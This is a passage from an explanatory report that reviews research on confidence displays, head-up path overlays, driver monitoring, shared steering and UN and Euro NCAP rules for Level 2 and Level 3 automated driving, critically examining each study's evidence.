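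People's stated trust may also adjust faster than their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021), 42 students watched videos of an automated car in difficult situations. In each of three sessions, they first saw ten videos in which the car always coped, for half the students, or always failed, for the other half. They then saw 20 more, in which it coped with 95%, 80% or 70% of situations. Each video paused before the outcome so that the students could say whether they would take over.

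Participants' trust ratings soon reflected the car's accuracy. The ratings adjusted within about two videos after ten successes, and within about four after ten failures. Decisions about taking over depended on which ten videos participants had seen first, and the car's accuracy had no significant effect on those decisions. This suggests that after months of trouble-free driving, a yellow light could change a driver's opinion of the car without changing the driver's habit of looking away.

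The measure of behaviour makes that conclusion less certain. For each student, the researchers calculated the share of videos in which the decision matched what the car needed. A student who never chose to take over would score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 in the three sessions despite behaving the same way in each. The score therefore mixes willingness to rely on the car with skill at predicting failures. The students also weren't driving, so a wrong decision had no consequences.

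### Watching the display instead of the road

The best evidence that a display can take drivers' eyes off the road comes from a Level 2 experiment. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 people aged 39 to 65 drive a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. In the main test drives, an event such as a sharp bend, fog or a stretch without lane markings occurred every 90 seconds. The car kept steering through most of these events but sometimes stopped.

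Half the drivers had an ordinary dashboard that showed whether the automation was on. The others saw a cloud on the dashboard that grew and turned yellow, then red, as the automation approached its limit, while a text message gave the cause and the action to take. When the automated steering stopped, they also heard a descending series of notes and felt the wheel vibrate.

| Where the lane markings disappeared | With the limit display | Ordinary dashboard |
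|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the dashboard before the steering stopped | 13% | 5% |
| Average distance from the lane centre afterwards, first test drive | 1.48 metres | 1.36 metres |
| Average distance from the lane centre afterwards, last test drive | 1.01 metres | 1.14 metres |

Drivers with the limit display looked at the dashboard significantly more, but they didn't keep to their lane significantly better. Both groups improved with practice, but in the last drive they still drifted more than a metre from the lane centre on average. A 1.9-metre-wide car in a 3.6-metre lane crosses the line after drifting 0.85 metres.

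Monsaingeon and colleagues counted looking more at the dashboard as a sign of appropriate attention. That is doubtful when a lane line is worn or missing, because the driver needs to see the road. The message also appeared only about three seconds before the automated steering stopped, so a driver who read it had little time left to look up.

The fog results support this criticism. In fog, drivers with the limit display stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the other group, yet they looked at the dashboard no more often. The researchers suggest that these drivers noticed the cloud in their peripheral vision without reading the text. The sound and the vibration could also explain the benefit, since the experiment tested all three signals together.

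The display had two other drawbacks. Drivers rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60 with it, compared with 16.2 without it. Drivers had also reported more effort with the heartbeat. Trust rose more between the first and last test drives with the display, although drivers' control of the car was better only in fog. A display that raises trust without improving takeovers could make drivers look away more in the long run, and three weeks may be too short to see that.

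### When the harm outweighs the benefit

A display might help with some failures and make drivers worse at handling others. To compare the two effects, let h be the share of failures that the display warns of. Without a display, drivers fail to recover in time from a share r0 of all failures. With one, they fail to recover from a share rf of the failures it warns of and a share ru of those it doesn't. Overall, the unrecovered share with the display is h × rf + (1 − h) × ru. The display helps if this is less than r0, which is the same as:

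h(r0 − rf) > (1 − h)(ru − r0)

The left side is what drivers gain when the display warns them, and the right side is what they lose when it doesn't.

A second example uses invented figures and the stricter display, which warns of 40% of failures (h = 0.4). Suppose drivers fail to recover from 50% of failures without a display (r0 = 0.5), and from 20% when they get a warning (rf = 0.2). The table shows what happens to 100 failures as drivers become worse at catching those that come without a warning.

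| Unrecovered share without a warning (ru) | Unrecovered out of 40 with a warning | Unrecovered out of 60 without a warning | Total with the display | Total with no display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 42 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 48 | 56 | 50 |

The benefit vanishes at ru = 0.7, so a display can make drivers noticeably more complacent before it causes as many crashes as it prevents.

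The break-even point depends heavily on h. With the same r0 and rf, a display that warned of more than 62.5% of failures would help even if drivers missed every unannounced one. The break-even point also depends on whether drivers respond to the warnings. If false alarms raised rf from 0.2 to 0.4, the stricter display would stop helping once ru reached about 0.57. Watching the gauge instead of the road could raise both rf and ru.

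By the same rule, the display can do the most harm to attentive drivers. Suppose a driver who watches the road fails to recover from 5% of failures without the display, and a warning reduces this to 2%. With h still at 0.4, the display does more harm than good if the driver fails to recover from more than 7% of unannounced failures. A driver absorbed in a game may already miss nearly all of these, as the Iowa drivers did with silent failures, so the display can hardly make that driver worse.

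This calculation counts all failures as equally serious and leaves out the harm from false alarms. It also assumes that drivers use the automation in the same places with and without a display. If a green light encouraged them to leave the automation on through roadworks, they would face more failures in total. The hardest quantity to find is ru. The Iowa team staged silent failures at full confidence but didn't report those failures by group.

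### Sensible at Level 3, complacent at Level 2

A driver who looks away while the display shows high confidence isn't necessarily complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes complacency as generally involving both too little monitoring and worse performance as a result. A Level 3 driver has no duty to watch the road before a takeover request. If the display is accurate, the driver can reasonably adapt their attention to the risk, watching a film while the display is green and looking up when it turns yellow.

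Even without a confidence display, people adjust how much they watch the road, to some extent, to how reliable the car seems. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people watch YouTube videos in a simulated Level 3 car. On a sunny drive with reliable automation, participants spent 42% of the time looking at the video. On a second drive, in heavy rain, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. They spent 27% of that drive looking at the video and chose to take over 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3.

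Because the rain, swerves and money came together, the experiment doesn't show which of them made people look up. A display would be most useful where drivers can't see or feel a problem coming. On a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. People watched the road more after the first swerve, but by the end of the drive they were watching it no more than at the start. It is hard to say whether this decline was adaptive or complacent, since they couldn't know whether the fault had gone.

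With the less strict display, which turned yellow before 80% of failures, a driver could see more failures without spending more time looking at the road. A driver who looks at the road 30% of the time, at random moments, will be looking during 30% of failures. If the same driver watches the road throughout every yellow minute and spends the rest of that 30% on green ones, the figure rises to about 85%. A driver who looked only during yellow minutes would still be watching during 80% of failures, while looking at the road just over 5% of the time.

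This argument for looking away fails at Level 2, where the driver must watch all the time. A driver who looked up only when the display turned yellow would miss 20% of failures, or 60% with the stricter display. Only the driver is responsible for catching those failures, and on a bend the car may leave its lane in less than two seconds.

Many Level 2 drivers don't watch the road all the time. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* adds to the evidence that their attention drifts, although its participants were students and research staff in a simulator, and it measured attention only indirectly. A display might well reduce the risk for someone who already looks at a phone for much of the journey, but it wouldn't make looking away safe. Attentive drivers would get the same display, and they could lose more than they gain if a green light led them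 to look away too.

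## What else can warn or re-engage the driver, and what do cars do now?

In the tar seam example, a confidence display keeps showing a high reading, and the driver has no way to check it. A head-up display could instead draw the car's planned path as a green line over the view ahead. The line would bend along the seam towards the next lane, and anyone looking through the windscreen could see that it was wrong while the car was still in the right place.

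Suppose the line covers the next three seconds, or 75 metres at 25 metres a second. If the path is a metre off at that distance, the end of the line will be off by more than a quarter of the lane's width, which should be visible. But the projection has to be accurate, because an alignment error of half a degree shifts the line by about 0.65 metres at 75 metres, enough to make good steering look bad or hide the start of a drift.

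The display also has to show what steers the car. In openpilot 0.11, the planned path is better to draw than the lane lines, because the lines on the screen don't affect the steering. A driver could find them correct and still be surprised by where the car goes.

### Six silent failures with a head-up display

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested both kinds of picture in failures that the car did not announce. Their 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, all had driver-assistance systems in their own cars or knew them well. They sat in a moving simulator while a Level 2 car drove a loop through a city, by day for half of them and by night for the rest. There were four groups of 12:

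- One group had no overlay.
- The second saw coloured boxes with labels around the objects that the car had detected.
- The third saw a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds, with shading for its stopping margin.
- The fourth saw the boxes and the path together.

The researchers left confidence scores off the boxes to avoid overloading people, so the experiment can't show whether these pictures work better than a confidence display.

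Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle. Three were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. The car issued no takeover requests. The only clue was a missing box, a planned path that ran through the hazard, or both, depending on the group. None of the failures involved a lost lane line, though one happened at roadworks.

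After each event, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car.

| Overlay | Self-rated awareness, compared with no overlay | Trust, compared with no overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

(Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and ran from 2.3 to 7. Trust ratings averaged 45.7 and ran from 0 to 91.)

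Drivers with only the boxes also rated their awareness higher than drivers with both overlays did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too cluttered, which is plausible, but 12 people per group is weak evidence for it.

They present the gain in trust as a benefit, but it is an odd one, because drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Perhaps drivers trusted the car more because the green line let them see the failure coming, or perhaps a smooth line makes any car look competent. If the second explanation is right, the path overlay has the same drawback as a confidence bar that stays green.

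Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 events in the published totals, or 85%, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. (Six events for each of 48 drivers would make 288, so about a quarter are missing.) The odds of a successful takeover were about a fifteenth as high at night as by day, and about nine times higher for visible hazards than for hidden ones. The type of overlay had no significant effect in the same statistical model, which also accounted for drivers' awareness and how safe they felt.

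The paper contradicts itself about the night drives. Its results show that drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but its discussion says they were more aware and bases a "night-time vigilance effect" on that. Sensors did pick up signs of muscle preparation more often in the dark. But drivers also took over successfully less often at night, so the results are a better guide than the discussion.

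### Did awareness lead to better takeovers?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlays improved takeovers mainly by making drivers more aware. Their evidence is a *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of an overlay into a part that passes through awareness and a direct part:

total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is the overlay's effect on awareness, b is the link between awareness and successful takeovers, and c′ is any remaining effect of the overlay. They estimated b at 0.51. The last column below adds the two parts.

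| Overlay | Effect on awareness (a) | Part through awareness (a × b) | Direct part (c′) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.64 | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The paper's conclusion is based on the three parts in the middle column, which are all statistically significant. But for the planned path, the two parts cancel out, so by these estimates there was no overall improvement for awareness to explain. The boxes look better, but the 95% confidence interval for their direct part runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the sum is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues don't report a total effect on takeover success for any of the overlays.

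A bigger problem is that drivers rated their awareness after they had either taken over or failed to. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian knows that they noticed her, so success could have raised the ratings. The analysis would produce much the same numbers whether awareness improved takeovers or successful takeovers raised the ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The researchers also assigned the overlays at random but couldn't assign awareness, so naturally alert drivers may have rated themselves highly and taken over well with no help from the display.

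The experiment supports the claim that drivers with the boxes felt more aware, but testing the causal claim would require measuring awareness before the outcome. The heartbeat display study included such a measure: drivers answered questions about the traffic while the simulation was frozen.

### The planned path on its own

Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) studied whether drivers respond better to silent failures when they can see the car's planned path, in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*. An earlier abstract from Jung's laboratory, *Walking the Line*, describes a design of this kind, in which people monitor a simulated car that may be about to crash and gives no takeover request, and a head-up display shows some of them the car's planned route. According to Wang and colleagues, projecting the path improved takeovers.

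This evidence is more useful than a mediation analysis because it compares what drivers did. It applies to people who are already watching the road, as Level 2 drivers should be, since a line on the windscreen can do little for someone looking at a phone.

It may also matter whether the path is always visible. According to the US Department of Transportation's summary, *Improvement of driver active interventions during automated driving by displaying trajectory pointers* (2024), Sayaka Ono and colleagues compared two displays with 48 people in a simulator. One display constantly marked the car's future position, and the other notified drivers only when the car's trajectory changed. The constant markers should work better because a car that hasn't detected an obstacle doesn't change course to avoid it, so a display that responds only to changes shows nothing when the driver most needs it.

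### The red and green carpet

Overlays can also help the driver decide what to do after a takeover request. *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 25 people in a fixed simulator. A Level 3 car drove them along a motorway at 110 km/h while they played Angry Birds on a tablet. The seat vibrated to request a takeover 12 seconds before the car would have hit a vehicle ahead travelling at 58 km/h.

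Other cars were coming up in the left-hand lane at 150 km/h. In some takeovers they were about 165 metres behind, which left time to pull out. In others they were 50 metres behind and would arrive in 4.5 seconds, so the driver had to brake and let them pass. Every driver tried four versions of the display, with six takeovers in each:

| Display with the vibration | When there was room to pull out | When there was no room |
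|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sphere | Blue sphere around the slow vehicle | Blue sphere around the slow vehicle |
| Carpet | Green carpet along the left-hand lane | Red barrier along the lane markings |
| Arrow | Green arrow pointing left | Red arrow pointing backwards |

The displays did not significantly change how soon drivers looked up or first moved the steering wheel. The researchers had expected this, since people grab the wheel almost automatically. But drivers then made the right choice more often with the carpet or the arrow than with the sphere or the vibration alone. When there was room, they also changed lanes sooner with the carpet or arrow than with no display. Across all the displays, drivers chose correctly in 95.7% of the takeovers where they could pull out and 81.3% of those where they had to wait.

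When there was room to pull out, the sphere led to more unnecessary braking and fewer successful lane changes than no display. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers either didn't know what it meant or took it as a sign of danger. A confidence display may likewise alarm drivers without showing them what to do.

The carpet and arrow were always right, which makes them look safer than they would be on a road. About 70 metres after the request, when drivers had to wait, they turned their heads less with the arrow than with no display. They may have been looking at the arrow, or not checking the next lane. Either habit would be dangerous if the arrow pointed into traffic the car had failed to detect.

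When the car loses track of its lane, the driver usually has an easier choice, which is to keep steering along the road. A carpet would help most at roadworks, where two sets of markings make even that choice difficult. But the software has trouble identifying which set applies, so it could easily put the carpet in the wrong place.

### Watching the driver instead of the lane

Driver monitoring doesn't measure the lane, so it avoids the problem of the car's mistaken confidence. Level 2 cars typically check the driver's hands, gaze or both, and warn a driver who stops supervising, according to *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standard method for testing takeovers. comma's *openpilot Documentation* describes a camera-based version that alerts distracted and sleeping drivers.

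A small camera faces the driver, often with infrared light so it works in the dark. Software estimates from each image which way the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are open. A timer starts when the driver looks away from the road. If the timer runs out, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration. Some cars eventually slow down and stop.

A driver who looks away sets off these alerts no matter how sure the car is of its lane, so they work as well on the tar seam as anywhere else. They also reach people who would never look at a gauge. In Mountain View, where Autopilot checked only for force on the steering wheel, a camera might have detected that the driver was looking down.

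But an alert will rarely arrive in time to help with a particular failure. Suppose the timer lets the driver look away for five seconds. A car drifting by one degree at 25 metres a second crosses the lane line after about two seconds, so it may be well into the next lane before the alert sounds. Monitoring helps mostly by making long glances away from the road rarer. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for eight seconds and then at the road for four, two-thirds of failures will begin while the driver is looking away. If alerts cut each glance at the phone to four seconds, the share falls, but only to half. The driver could also learn to look up just before the timer runs out.

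A camera can also miss drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else. Mole and colleagues' participants steered slightly late and too gently when they were listening for letters, but a gaze timer would not have warned them because their eyes were on the road.

If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the car can alert them by interrupting it. In Gerber and colleagues' experiment, these interruptions also got people to look up more between them. A maker could also shorten the timer whenever lane confidence drops, so that the car uses its score without the driver having to read it. The timer would still stay long on the tar seam, because lane confidence wouldn't drop there.

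### Hands on a wheel that pushes back

A driver whose hands are already on the wheel doesn't need to reach for it before steering. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) found that hands-on drivers first steered an average of 3.7 seconds after a silent failure, compared with 8.5 seconds for hands-off drivers. At 25 metres a second, a car travels 120 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds. All the hands-on drivers made an active input before the car drifted across the lane boundary.

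The failure must have been fairly gentle, since a car that goes straight on at a bend can leave its lane in less than two seconds. In test-track work, however, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner or prevent crashes. Keeping hands on the wheel probably helps most when the driver can feel something through it.

Shared steering is designed to provide that feeling. A simple version pushes the wheel towards the automation's chosen angle by this rule:

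torque = k × (chosen angle − actual angle)

The stiffness k sets how hard the automation pushes. If k is 0.5 newton metres per degree and the driver holds the wheel four degrees from the chosen angle, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton metres. At the start of the tar seam, the wheel would begin to turn left under the driver's hands. Bainbridge feared that automation would hide this kind of cue. In George and colleagues' study, drivers responded sooner when they could feel this kind of force than when the automation steered alone.

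Stiffness could also indicate the automation's confidence. If k fell to 0.2 as the lane line faded, the same four degrees would produce a pull of only 0.8 newton metres, and the driver would feel the wheel go slack without looking at anything. As with other confidence signals, this would not reveal the mistake at the tar seam, where the automation would pull as firmly as before, but the driver would at least feel which way it was pulling.

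The drawback is that the driver has to keep steering. Many people buy lane centring to avoid that, and carmakers have been moving towards hands-free systems. Hussain and colleagues note that recent legislation is beginning to relax the requirement to keep hands on the wheel at Level 2. Drivers who let go lose the feedback through the wheel, which helped drivers most in their study.

### What today's dashboards show

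The signals in cars already on sale mostly show what mode the car is in. The most common lane display is the icon that Yang and colleagues studied, usually a pair of lines that fade or vanish when the system stops detecting the lane markings. The icon has two states, and a driver can't tell from it how poor the camera's view has to be before it changes.

General Motors puts a light bar on the steering wheel rim for Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. According to the company's owner's manuals, steady green means the system is steering, and blue means the driver is steering while the system is on standby. Flashing green means the driver should look at the road, and flashing red means the driver should take over. The bar is well placed, close to the driver's view of the road. It combines the system's mode with the results of eye monitoring, and it has no colour for when the system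 is still steering but its confidence is falling.

openpilot comes closest to a true confidence display. On the comma four, a coloured ball at the edge of the screen rises and falls and changes between green, yellow and red. comma's published code shows where the reading comes from, and it isn't the lane lines. The driving network predicts the chance that the driver will brake and the chance that the driver will override the steering, over several periods up to ten seconds ahead. The display takes the highest value of each and combines them:

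confidence = (1 − chance of braking) × (1 − chance of steering override)

If the two chances are 0.10 and 0.20, confidence is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

This reading is a forecast for the whole driving task, rather than a measure of the lane markings in a single camera frame. It might even drop at roadworks where the car is about to follow the old markings, if drivers in the training data usually intervened in such places. A detector's lane score probably wouldn't drop there, even though the car was about to follow the wrong lines.

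Another weakness is that it learns from interventions. Nervous drivers may step in when the car would have coped, and drivers may also miss a failure, so the network learns that nothing was wrong. The single reading also doesn't show what the doubt is about. A 0.28 chance of braking with no chance of a steering override also gives 0.72, but the driver should then be looking at the traffic ahead rather than the lane markings.

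| Signal | What makes it change | What happens on the tar seam |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-line icon | The system stops reporting a detected line | Probably nothing |
| Super Cruise light bar | The system's mode, or the driver's gaze | Nothing, unless the driver looks away |
| comma four's confidence ball | The predicted chance that the driver will brake or steer | It may fall if the network has learned that drivers intervene in similar scenes |

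### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and more than 50 contracting parties apply it. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. The takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally by slowing to a stop. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre.

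The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must look for at least two signs of responsiveness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Appropriately for Level 3, this is a much lower standard than watching the road. When the car issues a takeover request, it must also stop any film or game on its own screens, but it has no control over a phone in the driver's hand.

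Regulation 157 requires the car to show whether the automation is active, with a symbol and a second indication near the driver's line of sight, such as a light on the steering wheel's rim. It also requires separate signals for failures and takeover requests. None of these provisions requires the car to show how confident it is while driving normally.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, does a similar job for Level 2 systems and focuses mainly on keeping the driver engaged. The car has to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, give warnings that escalate within seconds, and eventually bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. It must show whether the system is off, on standby or active, and notify the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits. That last requirement applies when the system detects that it has lost a lane line, but it can't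 cover the tar seam. The 2024 version also doesn't require a graded warning as the line fades. Later amendments have widened what these systems may do, so the details depend on which version a car was approved under.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, cannot require anything, but carmakers design cars to score well in its ratings. Its 2026 protocols reward systems that track the driver's eyes and detect long glances away, repeated short ones and drowsiness. Its separate grading of assisted driving has also given credit for clear information about system status and for steering that lets the driver make a correction without switching the assistance off. A car can do well on all of this with a lane display that has only two states.
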